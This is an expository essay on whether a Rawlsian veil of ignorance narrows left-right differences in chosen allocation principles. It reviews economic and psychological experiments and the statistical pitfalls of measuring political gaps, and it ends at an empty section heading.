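# Political orientation and the choice of allocation principles with and without a veil of ignorance

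## The veil of ignorance, political orientation and how the link between them is measured

The veil of ignorance is a condition in which people choose a rule without knowing which position they will hold under it. The American philosopher John Rawls, who named the idea, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the principles of a just society are those its members would agree on if none of them knew their own class, wealth or talents. Institutions use milder forms of the veil. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen, and scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) treats such practices as related to Rawls's thought experiment because they keep bias out of a decision by withholding information.

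People on the left more often want help to go to those who have least, while people on the right are more willing to accept unequal shares, particularly when they think the recipients earned them. This difference may come partly from self-interest, since a tax that helps the poor costs the rich, and partly from convictions about fairness and beliefs about why people are poor. A veil of ignorance prevents people from knowing which rule would benefit them. Psychologists, economists and, in 2023, researchers at the AI company DeepMind have run experiments that bear on whether the political difference then shrinks.

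### What Rawls hides and what experimenters hide

Rawls explains the purpose of the veil with an example about taxes. A man who knew that he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that welfare taxes count as unjust, and a man who knew that he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. To prevent people from fitting principles to their own case, Rawls imagines an "original position" in which the parties to a social contract do not know their class, status, intelligence or strength. They also do not know their attitude to risk, how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They keep their general knowledge of economics, politics and psychology.

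The parties also do not know their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living, or their politics. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, count religious and political convictions among the facts that Rawls's veil covers. Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, add that the parties do not know even their own principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls excluded this knowledge because people form their desires and convictions under existing institutions. In a segregated society many people will hold racial prejudices, and a principle that took those prejudices as given would be a poor basis for judging segregation.

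Behind Rawls's own veil, people on the left and right cannot disagree, because nobody knows their own political orientation. All the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so Rawls can treat their choice as the choice of one person picked at random. This unanimity follows from how he defines the situation, so no survey could confirm or refute it.

An experimenter cannot do this to anyone. She can keep participants from knowing which payoff they will receive, but they arrive with their politics and still have them when they choose. Most studies hide only a person's income class, as Paulo and Pölzler point out, and leave gender, race and everything else in view. This is a position-only veil, and only under a veil of this kind can anyone ask how left and right differ. (Philosophers also speak of "thin" and "thick" veils, but not consistently. Paulo and Pölzler's thin veil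 already covers personal convictions, while the thin veil of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hides only which person the chooser is.)

Studies usually compare choices made behind the veil with those made in a known-position condition, in which participants learn their place before they choose. If the experimenter assigns places at random, right-wing participants are no more likely than left-wing ones to hold the good places. Outside the laboratory, income and politics are often related, so a political difference over taxes may partly reflect a difference in income. Random assignment removes that connection within the experiment, but it cannot undo any effect that a lifetime of being rich or poor has already had on participants' views.

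### Three principles in a group of four

Most experiments in this field offer some version of three principles. Under the prioritarian principle, help goes first to the worst-off. Under the maximising principle, help goes wherever it raises the group's total most. The floor principle combines the two by guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising the average above it.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan harvest 10, 20, 30 and 40 baskets of fruit. A helper has ten hours to give them. Better fields yield more per hour of work, so an hour of help adds one basket in Ana's field, two in Ben's, three in Cleo's and four in Dan's.

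| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| Prioritarian | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 110 | 27.5 |
| Floor of 15 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 125 | 31.25 |
| Maximising | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 140 | 35 |

The prioritarian principle gives Ana all ten hours, and the maximising principle gives them all to Dan. With a floor of 15 baskets, Ana gets the five hours she needs to reach it and Dan gets the rest. A floor of 10 baskets gives the same result as the maximising principle, and a floor of 20 gives the same result as the prioritarian one. Two people who both say they favour a floor may therefore favour quite different allocations.

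Rawls held that the parties in the original position would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In the example, that is the prioritarian row, where nobody has fewer than 20 baskets. He argued that the rule suits this unusual choice because the parties choose once and for good, have no basis for estimating probabilities, and could be left with a life they could not accept under some of the alternatives. They would reach what Rawls calls the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

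The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device in 1953, as Rawls acknowledges, and drew the opposite conclusion from it. A man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist is stating a personal preference, wrote Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance, 1/*n*, of being any of the *n* members of society. A rational person in that situation maximises expected utility, which here is the average of everyone's utility:

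(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Harsanyi objected that maximin amounts to treating the worst case as nearly certain. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash.

Harsanyi averages utility, and a basket may be worth more to Ana than to Dan, so it is a little too simple to say, as accounts of this dispute often do, that he predicts people will maximise the group's total return. Suppose that doubling a person's harvest is worth the same whatever she starts with (utility is the logarithm of the harvest). The prioritarian rule doubles Ana's harvest and the maximising rule doubles Dan's, so the two tie. The floor of 15 multiplies both harvests by one and a half, which is worth more than doubling just one of them, so it is the best of the three. If utility rises with the square root of the harvest instead, the maximising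 rule is best. A participant who picks the floor principle has therefore not refuted Harsanyi.

Experiments can show which principles people find fair when they do not know their place, but they do not refute Rawls. He and Harsanyi were reasoning about idealised choosers, and Allard and Cova doubt that the behaviour of real people can overturn a conclusion about imaginary ones. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and he warned against applying intuitions about sharing particular goods among particular people, which is what most experiments study. The equal-chance assumption is also disputed. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, a recent paper, argues against the version that the philosopher Lara Buchak relies on.

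What people favour behind a veil varies with the experiment's set-up. In the best-known experiment, by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in 1987, groups of participants chose among four principles before learning their income class. Allard and Cova report that 25 of the 29 groups chose a principle with an income floor and that none chose to maximise the gains of the worst-off. Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, observed wide support for utilitarianism. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang, Greene and Bazerman, in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, found that reasoning from behind a veil made people more likely to give to a more effective charity and to favour saving more lives. The DeepMind researchers offered only the prioritarian and maximising principles, and a majority chose the prioritarian one. A veil therefore doesn't consistently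 push people towards left-wing or right-wing principles, and a difference between left and right found with one set of principles may not hold with another.

### Measuring political orientation

The political gap is the difference between left and right in how often they choose a given principle. Researchers commonly classify people as left or right by asking where they place themselves on a left-right scale, where they place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale, which party they identify with, or how they last voted. Strictly speaking, only the two scales measure political orientation. Party identity is closer to group membership, and people vote as they do for many reasons.

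In the United States these measures agree fairly well. Two parties dominate, "liberal" is the ordinary word for the left, and most people who call themselves conservative vote Republican. Elsewhere "liberal" can mean other things. In much of continental Europe a liberal favours free markets, and Australia's Liberal Party is on the centre-right. In Britain the word may suggest relaxed views on personal morality, or the Liberal Democrats. A British voter who wants public ownership of the railways and much lower immigration could truthfully place herself on the left of a left-right scale and at the conservative end of a liberal-conservative one. Votes can also be hard to interpret, because people vote tactically, or for a local candidate, or stay at home, and where six parties compete there may be no obvious line between left and right.

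The choice of political scale matters more for allocation than for most topics, because a rule for sharing resources engages economic views, while a single self-placement mixes economic views with cultural ones. In the DeepMind paper *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) gave residents of the United Kingdom both a liberal–conservative scale and a left–right scale. In the first study, the liberal–conservative scale accounted for 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil and the left–right scale for 1.0%. The participants behind the veil were only some of the 209 people in the study's analysis, so a difference that small could easily be chance. But a scale that measures economic views poorly will usually make political differences in people's choices look smaller than they are, with or without a veil, so a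 weak link may be due to the questionnaire.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a newspaper reports that "politics made little difference behind the veil". The sentence could mean any of the following.

- **Agreement:** most people on the left and most people on the right choose the same principle behind the veil.
- **Weak prediction:** behind the veil, knowing a person's orientation tells us little about what she will choose.
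- **Narrowing:** orientation predicts choice less behind the veil than it does when people know their positions.

Only narrowing implies that the veil weakens the link between politics and choice. The other two describe the situation behind the veil without comparing it to anything.

Agreement, weak prediction and a narrowing gap can each occur without the other two. If 95% of the left and 55% of the right choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, there is agreement, since both sides have a majority for it, but orientation still predicts a great deal. If the figures are 52% and 48%, orientation predicts almost nothing, yet nobody would call this agreement, because each side is split almost evenly and only the left has a majority for the principle. If the figures are 70% and 65% behind the veil and 45% and 40% with positions known, there is agreement and weak prediction behind the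 veil but no narrowing, because the gap is five points in both conditions. If the gap falls from 60 points to 40, it has narrowed, but orientation still strongly predicts what people choose.

To test whether the veil narrows political differences in choice, researchers must therefore relate orientation to choice both behind the veil and when participants know their positions. Weidinger and colleagues did so only behind the veil, so their percentages bear on whether orientation predicts choice weakly there, but can't show whether the veil narrows the differences.

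A veil of ignorance does not necessarily narrow the political gap in the choice of allocation principles, and could widen it. If positions are assigned by lot and everyone who knows their position picks the rule that pays them most, half of each political side will gain from the prioritarian principle and choose it, so the gap will be zero. Behind the veil, self-interest no longer settles the choice, so people rely on their convictions and a gap appears. Real participants are less purely self-interested, but this effect still works against narrowing.

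### Percentage points and odds ratios

Even with the right comparison, researchers can measure the change in the gap in two ways and reach different conclusions. The invented result below is an example.

| Choosing the prioritarian principle | Positions known | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 90% |
| Right | 40% | 80% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 10 |
| Odds, left | 60/40 = 1.5 | 90/10 = 9 |
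| Odds, right | 40/60 = 0.67 | 80/20 = 4 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not. The odds ratio is the odds among people on the left divided by the odds among people on the right. The veil has halved the political gap in percentage points but has not changed the odds ratio.

Both calculations are correct. Out of every hundred people on each side, 20 more left-wingers than right-wingers chose the prioritarian principle when positions were known, and 10 more did so behind the veil. This gap in percentage points is the relevant measure for anyone who wants to know how much open disagreement a rule will meet. A randomly chosen left-winger and a randomly chosen right-winger would pick different principles 52% of the time with positions known and 26% of the time behind the veil, which is a large improvement. Very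 little of it has to do with politics, because nearly everyone moved towards one principle and disagreement also fell between people on the same side. Two such people would have disagreed 48% of the time with positions known and, averaging the two sides, 25% of the time behind the veil.

The odds ratio describes how strongly orientation is associated with choice, given how popular the principle is overall. In this example the veil multiplies the odds of a prioritarian choice by six on both the left (from 1.5 to 9) and the right (from 0.67 to 4). The gap in percentage points shrinks because the left, already at 60%, has less room to rise. On this reading, people's politics matter as much to their choices behind the veil as without it. This reading answers a psychological question and assumes that odds are the natural scale for a person's inclination to choose something. That assumption is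 a convention of statistical modelling and could be mistaken.

Researchers usually test the change in the gap by adding an interaction term to a regression, which lets the effect of orientation differ between the two conditions. The type of regression determines the scale. With these figures, a linear regression would give an interaction of ten percentage points, while a logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no choices, would give exactly zero because it works in the logarithm of the odds. The two can even give results in opposite directions. If the figures behind the veil had been 98% and 92%, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 6 while the odds ratio rose from 2.25 to about 4.3. Readers can work out both results if a study publishes all four percentages, but not if it publishes only a coefficient.

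A third statistic, the share of variation explained, can also mislead. With equal numbers on the left and right, Nagelkerke's R², the version Weidinger and colleagues use, would be about 5.3% in the known-position column and 3.5% behind the veil. A ten-point political gap can therefore produce a figure of only 3.5% when both sides lean heavily the same way.

Chance is another serious obstacle. With 80 people in each of the four groups of the example, the ten-point change in the gap has a standard error of about 9.6 points, so chance could easily produce it. The 20-point gap would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance and the 10-point gap would not, but that difference would not show that the veil had removed the effect of politics. To have an 80% chance of detecting the original 20-point gap, a researcher needs about 95 people on each side, or 190 in all. To have the same chance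 of detecting a ten-point fall in the gap, she needs roughly 570 in each of the four groups, or about 2,300 people.

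## The view that the veil narrows political differences

The argument that the veil narrows political differences begins with financial self-interest. Income and politics are related, so part of the disagreement between left and right may be between people who would pay for redistribution and people who would receive it. Few see themselves that way, because they sincerely come to believe that the rule that benefits them is also the fair one. Behind a veil, nobody knows which rule would benefit them, and everyone has the same reason to worry about the worst positions, since anyone could end up in one. People on the left and right should therefore choose more similarly than they do when they know their positions.

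### From material interest to a political gap

Income is related to views on redistribution, but it explains only part of the political divide. *In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) analysed thirty years of answers to the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. One question asks whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor, on a scale from 1 to 7. Richer respondents were more likely to choose the answer most strongly opposed. After Bjerk adjusted for income, age, education, race and sex, conservatives were still 12.5 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose that answer, and liberals were 3.5 points less likely, a difference of 16 points between liberals and conservatives with the same income.

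Age differences also hint that self-interest matters. People's relative incomes become more stable as they get older. Americans in a long-running panel study moved an average of 19 percentiles up or down the income distribution between the ages of 23 and 25, but only 10 between 45 and 47. If people support redistribution partly as insurance, their views should become more extreme as they learn where they stand. Bjerk found that 7% of people aged 20 to 25 chose the strongest opposition to redistribution and 17% the strongest support, compared with 16% and 22% of those aged 60 to 65. Older people differ from younger ones in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

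There is better evidence that people adjust their idea of fairness to suit their own interests. In a 2011 experiment by Kriss, Loewenstein and others, Chinese and American participants judged how the two countries should divide the cost of reducing climate change. Both groups thought the United States should pay more than half, but the Chinese participants put its share much higher than the Americans did. *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, by Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, lists three ways such a bias could link high income to low support for redistribution: richer people may believe more strongly that hard work explains inequality, hold different views of what is fair, or have a different impression of what others think acceptable.

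Even if all this is right, the veil narrows the political gap only under a certain condition, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose each person asks for between 0% and 100% redistribution. Someone who follows only her interest asks for 100% if she would gain and 0% if she would lose. Someone who follows only her convictions asks for the same amount whatever her position. Most people are somewhere in between, and *w* is the weight they give to interest. Behind the veil, people choose based only on their convictions and their caution about risk. If both sides are equally cautious, caution does not affect the gap.

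Gap with positions known = *w* × (difference in the share who gain) + (1 − *w*) × (difference in convictions)

Gap behind the veil = difference in convictions

The veil therefore narrows the gap between left and right only if they differ more in their interests than in their convictions. The invented figures below use a weight of 0.7.

| | Left has lower incomes | Positions drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
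| Difference in the share who gain | 30 points | 0 points |
| Difference in convictions | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap with positions known | 24 points | 3 points |
| Gap behind the veil | 10 points | 10 points |

In the first column, the left has more to gain from redistribution, and the veil cuts the gap from 24 points to 10. In the second, a lottery has made the two sides' interests equal, and the veil widens the gap from 3 points to 10. Most laboratory experiments resemble the second column, so they could miss a narrowing that would happen in politics. A defender of the narrowing view can add that the 10-point difference in convictions may itself come from people's incomes, and that thinking behind a veil might lead people to revise those convictions, which an afternoon in a laboratory can test only weakly.

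### What people choose once they know their place

Bjerk ran the plainest experiment on how far interest drives the choice. He recruited 86 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned tokens by answering questions on mathematics, vocabulary, sport or films. The computer drew each student's pay per correct answer at random, between 2 and 17 tokens, so luck counted as well as skill. Every student proposed a share *p* of everyone's earnings to put into a common pot and divide equally, and the experimenter carried out one proposal picked at random. A student's payoff was:

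(1 − *p*) × own earnings + *p* × average earnings

A student who earned 12 tokens in a group averaging 8 would keep all 12 if *p* were zero, receive 11 if it were 0.25, and receive 8 if it were 1. Anyone who earned more than the average therefore does best with no redistribution, and anyone who earned less does best with complete redistribution.

Half of the students made their proposal before they knew their rate of pay, the type of question or their score. The other half made it after seeing their own earnings and everyone else's. Behind the veil, the median proposal was to redistribute 35%, and fewer than one in ten students wanted complete equality. When earnings were known, almost 70% of proposals were for either no redistribution or complete redistribution. Over 70% of students with above-average earnings proposed none, and almost 60% of those with below-average earnings proposed complete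 redistribution. The result was much the same when Bjerk dropped the questions and set earnings purely by chance.

He concludes that most people who ask for redistribution behind a veil want to insure themselves against ending up poor. This would support the narrowing view, because left and right could share that motive without sharing an idea of justice. But students who said they would pay more to bet on a coin toss, and so presumably minded risk less, did not ask for less redistribution behind the veil, which fits poorly with the insurance explanation.

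Bjerk also asked about politics, so his experiment is one of the few that can be used to estimate how the veil changes the political gap. Conservatives asked for about 5 points less redistribution than liberals behind the veil, and about 1 point more when earnings were known. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than a quarter of the students called themselves conservative, or about ten in each condition, and the shift between the two estimates is 6 points with a standard error of roughly 9. The veil brought rich and poor closer together in this experiment, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction on the gap between liberals and conservatives.

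*Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) reports a larger experiment at Brown University, which offered 336 students, in groups of 21, payoffs from $0.11 to $100 distributed like American incomes. Each student first chose a tax rate as an impartial spectator, an outsider with no stake in the distribution, although in most sessions the spectator paid a small fee for raising the tax. Each then chose again as a group member who did not yet know her income. In seven of the sixteen sessions, students could revise this choice once they knew their rank. Those in the top ten places then chose an average tax of 20.7%, and those below chose an average of 83.1%.

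Political orientation was most clearly related to the chosen tax when students chose as spectators, the role in which self-interest mattered least. Students who were one standard deviation more liberal chose a tax 4.6 points higher in that role. Durante and colleagues single out only one personal characteristic, the number of economics courses taken, as related to the tax students chose when they knew their rank. The model predicts roughly this pattern when a lottery or a quiz makes income unrelated to politics. Students who had chosen high taxes as spectators also chose somewhat higher taxes when they knew their rank, so their convictions still had some influence, but these convictions added little to what rank already explained.

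The Brown experiment also shows how easily self-interest can influence choices made behind a veil. In some rounds income depended on a general-knowledge quiz or the computer game Tetris, and students guessed in advance how they would rank. Those who expected to come first or second chose an average tax of 3.3%, and those who expected one of the last three places chose 76.4%. About half of the guesses were too optimistic. A veil removes this influence only if people cannot predict their place, and a voter thinking about next year's taxes usually can.

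Vuletich, Gray and Payne (2023), in *People's Preferences for Inequality Respond Instantly to Changes in Status*, tested how quickly people's preferences change once they know their status. Across two experiments with 138 participants, people voted on how to distribute rewards, first behind a veil and then after a game of chance had given them a status, which changed repeatedly over five rounds. Behind the veil, participants preferred a distribution that favoured those at the top. Once they knew their status, those at the top were content with that choice, while those at the bottom wanted more equality, and people changed their minds when their status changed. The paper's summary compares people by status but does not compare left and right.

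In this experiment the rich kept to the choice made behind the veil and the poor abandoned it, although supporters of redistribution often assume that self-interest makes the rich resist equality. Removing self-interest could therefore move the left towards the right as easily as the reverse. The economics blog Marginal Revolution concluded that we should look for selfish motives behind demands for equality. That is too hasty as a general rule, because in Bjerk's experiment both high and low earners moved away from the moderate level that people chose behind the veil.

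In these experiments, a lottery or a short test decided who was rich. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation*, instead used participants' real ages. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old has arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. Giving it to the younger patient saves 55 years of life instead of 15, while "first come, first served" favours the older one.

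Some participants judged whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. Others first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient, reported what they would selfishly want, and then answered the same moral question. The figures are from the second study, which had 1,256 participants after exclusions.

| Age of participant | Acceptable, no veil exercise | Acceptable, after veil exercise | Wanted it during the exercise |
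|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65.8% | 61.8% | 82.9% |
| 31–59 | 47.4% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
| 60 and over | 32.9% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The youngest and oldest groups were 33 percentage points apart without the exercise and level after it. The odds ratio shows the same pattern, so the result does not depend on the choice of scale. However, the veil group had only 37 people over 60, and a gap of 8 points remained when the researchers included everyone who had failed a comprehension check.

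The last column of the table shows that young and old participants were still 21 points apart in what they wanted while imagining themselves behind the veil. Their answers converged only in the moral judgement they made afterwards. The veil exercise may therefore have worked more by reminding older participants that the younger patient's claim was also reasonable than by giving everyone the same preference.

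This is the best evidence that a veil can remove a difference between groups with opposed interests, but the groups were defined by age. Huang and colleagues also asked participants for their political leaning and party, but did not analyse the effect of the veil by politics. They have published the raw data, so anyone could check whether liberals and conservatives also moved closer together.

### Whether conservatives follow their own interest more closely

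The narrowing view would gain support if one side were more self-interested than the other. For example, liberals and conservatives might have the same convictions and all choose to redistribute 50% behind a veil, but liberals might give self-interest a weight of 0.4 and conservatives 0.8. Among people who know they are rich, and so would gain most from no redistribution, liberals would then ask for 30% and conservatives for 10%. The veil would remove this 20-point gap, which comes from the difference in self-interest rather than from principle.

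Among people who know they are poor, the same assumption reverses the gap. Poor conservatives would ask for 90% and poor liberals for 70%. If a lottery assigns equal numbers of liberals and conservatives to each position, the two gaps cancel, and an experimenter who looks only at the overall averages will find no political gap with or without the veil. A difference in selfishness therefore predicts that the veil will narrow the gap among the rich and among the poor separately, but will narrow the overall gap only where conservatives are more often rich.

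The experiments give little sign of a political difference without the veil. In *What Motivates Political Preferences?*, Esarey, Salmon and Barrilleaux (2012) had participants earn money by answering spelling questions for three periods, propose a redistributive tax, work under it for three more, and then propose another. Participants had a good idea of how well they spelled compared with the others before they made a proposal. They voted almost entirely according to their interest, with above-average earners wanting low taxes and below-average earners wanting high ones. Their economic ideology was unrelated to their behaviour.

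The lack of an average effect does not by itself prove that the two sides are equally selfish, because opposite gaps among rich and poor would cancel out. But if nearly everybody votes for their own interest, neither side can do so much less often than the other. Other experiments support this conclusion. Williams (2021), in *Do distributional preferences reverse on a dollar?*, asked people to vote between two income distributions with opposite effects on their group, and for the vast majority self-interest outweighed all concerns for others combined. In an experiment where participants decided how much to contribute to a common fund, Anderson and Mellor found that neither liberals nor supporters of either main American party contributed more, though there was some evidence that liberals were more trusting and more trustworthy.

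These results support the narrowing view's premise that self-interest drives choice when people know their position. But self-interest had such a strong effect that people who knew their position showed almost no political gap for a veil to narrow. The case for the view therefore has to rest on conditions outside the laboratory, where income and politics are correlated.

A second experiment by the same team gives a reason to expect a gap between left and right. In *Social Insurance and Income Redistribution in a Laboratory Experiment* (2012), Esarey, Salmon and Barrilleaux found that ideology was related to people's willingness to reduce inequality when luck caused it, but not when it had other causes. When an experimenter assigns places by lottery, all the inequality comes from luck. Left and right may also value different things. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) found that Americans who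 put equality ahead of efficiency were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama.

### Bush voters, Kerry voters and three unlabelled charts

The result that people most readily cite for agreement across politics comes from *Building a Better America* (Norton and Ariely, 2011), a survey of 5,522 Americans from a large online panel in December 2005. The respondents' incomes and 2004 presidential votes were close to those of the country as a whole. They read a definition of wealth (everything a person owns, minus debts), then saw three unlabeled pie charts, each showing a nation's wealth divided among five equal-sized groups of people, from richest to poorest.

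One chart showed perfect equality. Another showed the United States, where the richest fifth owned 84% of the wealth, the next fifth 11%, and the poorest two-fifths about 0.3% combined. The third showed a distribution between these two. Respondents saw the charts in pairs and chose which nation they would rather join, given that they "would be randomly assigned to a place in the distribution".

About 92% of respondents preferred the middle chart to the American one, including 90.2% of those who had voted for the Republican George W. Bush and 93.5% of those who had voted for the Democrat John Kerry. Income made as little difference, with 92.1% of those earning under $50,000 and 89.1% of those earning over $100,000 choosing the middle chart. Respondents only slightly preferred the middle chart to perfect equality.

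The middle chart became known as Sweden, and the headline finding as a preference for Sweden over America, although respondents chose between two patterns and expressed no opinion about a country. The chart showed how Sweden divides income, not wealth. Norton and Ariely explain in a note that Swedish wealth is also extremely concentrated at the top, so a chart of it would not have provided a clear contrast.

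By the standards of the previous section, the survey shows that the two sides agreed and that political orientation only weakly predicted people's choices. Very large majorities of both Kerry and Bush voters chose the middle chart, with a gap of 3.3 points between them. With well over 2,000 people on each side, chance is unlikely to explain even this small gap. Kerry voters' odds of choosing the middle chart were about one and a half times those of Bush voters.

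The survey can't show that the veil narrows political differences, because Norton and Ariely never asked the question without it. If Bush voters had expected to keep their own place in the distribution, far fewer might have chosen the middle chart, or 90% might have chosen it again. DeepMind's researchers reported agreement across political orientations in 2023. Their study included people who knew their positions, but they examined how politics related to choice only among people behind the veil.

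The charts also made agreement easy. In the American one, a person assigned at random has two chances in five of owning almost nothing. The pie charts showed shares of wealth but not the total, so respondents had no reason to think that the unequal nation was richer. If all three nations have the same total wealth, the American distribution adds risk without a higher average, and a selfish person who dislikes risk will reject it whatever their politics. Someone on the right who accepts inequality because she thinks it makes a country more prosperous had no way to act on that belief. The survey had no option that matched the maximising principle in the fruit harvest.

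Dunn, Buchtel and Aknin (2011) drew a more hopeful lesson in *Consensus at the Heart of Division*, suggesting that partisan quarrels may rest on shared intuitions. Two of them, with Norton, had earlier asked Americans how happy people would be at various incomes. Respondents expected almost no difference between $500,000 a year and $1 million, but a large one between $10,000 and $35,000. If left and right agree that money matters most to those who have little, both will avoid a nation whose poorest people are destitute, even if the veil changes no one's mind.

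Another commentary, *A New Veil of Ignorance?* (2011), raised the puzzle of why these respondents seemed to vote against their own preferences, a less familiar pattern than voting against one's interests. Norton and Ariely had suggested that Americans may not know how unequal their country is, may be too optimistic about their chances of moving up, or may disagree so strongly about the causes of inequality that they never notice what they agree on.

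### The ideal distribution and the dispute over percentages

After the charts, the same respondents estimated what percentage of American wealth each fifth of the population owned, then stated what each fifth should ideally own. Later accounts often conflate this task with the first, but Norton and Ariely say they removed the veil for it. On average, respondents thought the richest fifth owned 59% and should ideally own 32%. Kerry voters wanted more equality than Bush voters did, but both groups wanted less inequality than they believed existed, and neither wanted perfect equality.

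This second result weakens the case that the veil caused the first. If Bush and Kerry voters broadly agree about the ideal distribution without a veil, they may have agreed about the charts for reasons unrelated to hiding their places. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in much more than the veil. People describing an ideal society also have nothing immediate to gain from their answer, so they are closer to spectators than to participants who know their payoff.

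Critics have mostly objected to asking for percentages. The instructions gave two examples, 20% for every fifth and 100% for a single fifth, and people who start from 20% may not move far enough from it. Few will notice what ratio of wealth their percentages imply. To make the richest fifth twenty times as wealthy as the poorest, a respondent would have to write something like 50% and 2.5%, and 2.5% seems stingy even to someone who has no objection to that ratio. Kimmo Eriksson and Brent Simpson made this objection in 2012 in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, and found that people accepted considerably more inequality when asked for the average wealth of each group instead. The two original authors replied in the same journal that Americans want less inequality than they perceive, however the question is asked.

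The reply defends the claim that people want more equality better than it defends the claim that left and right agree. If the questionnaire's format pulls everyone's answers towards 20%, it also pulls the answers of left and right towards each other, and may account for some of the consensus. The objection doesn't apply to the choice between charts, which didn't require anyone to write down a percentage.

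Ariely and Lucía Macchia later ran a study that put the veil into the task itself. *Eliciting preferences for redistribution across domains* (Macchia and Ariely, 2021) reports a March 2015 survey of more than 5,000 Americans about wealth, access to good educational resources and good health. Respondents imagined joining a country at a random income level and divided each resource among the five income groups. (The paper describes the 2011 ideal task as having used a veil too, which contradicts the original paper.) The researchers summarised each answer with the Gini index, which is 0 when every group has the same amount and rises towards 1 as inequality grows.

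| | Estimated Gini | Ideal Gini behind the veil | Republicans' ideal minus Democrats' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.399 | 0.268 | 0.025 |
| Education | 0.183 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Health | 0.096 | 0.047 | 0.010 (not significant) |

People accepted a fair amount of inequality in wealth and almost none in education or health. In wealth, the gap between political groups is about a fifth of the gap between the inequality respondents thought existed and the inequality they wanted, so Macchia and Ariely reasonably say that there was more consensus than disagreement. In education, the political gap is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average ideal of 0.05. The level of political agreement thus depends on the resource, and a result about health care or schooling may not hold for money.

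Macchia and Ariely take the consensus as a sign that the veil is a sensible way to find out what kind of society people want. But their survey, like the 2011 one, had no comparison group that knew its position, and they accept that other question formats might give different results. The averages don't suggest that the veil made people more egalitarian. Respondents behind the veil gave the richest fifth 38% of the wealth, compared with 32% in the 2005 task without a veil, although the ten years and the changes in wording between the surveys make that difference hard to interpret.

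Richer respondents also wanted a more unequal distribution of wealth, even though they were told to imagine that their place in it would be random. Perhaps people don't really forget their position when asked to, or perhaps years of being well off had already persuaded the richer respondents that inequality is fair. Neither possibility explains the rest of the political gap so easily, because Republicans wanted more inequality in wealth than Democrats who earned the same.

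## The view that political values survive the veil

If political values survive the veil, we would expect the difference that Macchia and Ariely found between Republicans and Democrats with the same income. People on the left and right disagree about whether hard workers should keep what they earn and how much total wealth a society should give up for equality, and they keep these convictions behind a veil that hides only their position in society.

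The second step of the argument is that people behind the veil don't know which rule would earn them the most, so they have little to base their choice on except their caution about risk and their convictions. Political orientation may therefore explain a larger share of people's choices behind the veil than without it, even if nobody's convictions change.

### How politics can explain more while the gap stays the same

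Suppose left-wingers think on average that a group should share out 60% of its income equally, and right-wingers think 40%. Within each side, half the members would ask for 10 points more than their side's average and half for 10 points less. A lottery then makes half of each side rich and half poor. Those who learn they are poor ask for 20 points more than they otherwise would, and those who learn they are rich ask for 20 points less.

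| Share to redistribute | Known to be poor | Known to be rich | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% or 90% | 30% or 50% | 50% or 70% |
| Right | 50% or 70% | 10% or 30% | 30% or 50% |

The left asks for 60% on average and the right for 40% in both conditions, so the political gap is always 20 points. The spread of answers around that gap is much smaller behind the veil. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which here is a simple sum:

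Positions known: 100 (politics) + 400 (interest) + 100 (individual opinion) = 600

Behind the veil: 100 (politics) + 100 (individual opinion) = 200

Politics accounts for a sixth of the variance when people know their positions and for half of it behind the veil.

In the previous section's model, people who gave weight to their interest gave less weight to their convictions, so a lottery produced a wider gap behind the veil. Here people add their interest to their convictions, and the gap stays the same. The difference between the two models matters less when participants choose between two options, as in many experiments. Suppose the same people vote on whether to redistribute at least 45%. With positions known, 75% of the left and 50% of the right vote yes. Behind the veil, the left's share rises to 100% and the right's stays at 50%, so the gap doubles from 25 points to 50 even though nobody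 has changed her mind about what is fair.

All this assumes that a lottery assigns the positions. If right-wingers are richer, the veil can still narrow the gap, as in the previous section.

### Two voting rules, with and without a veil

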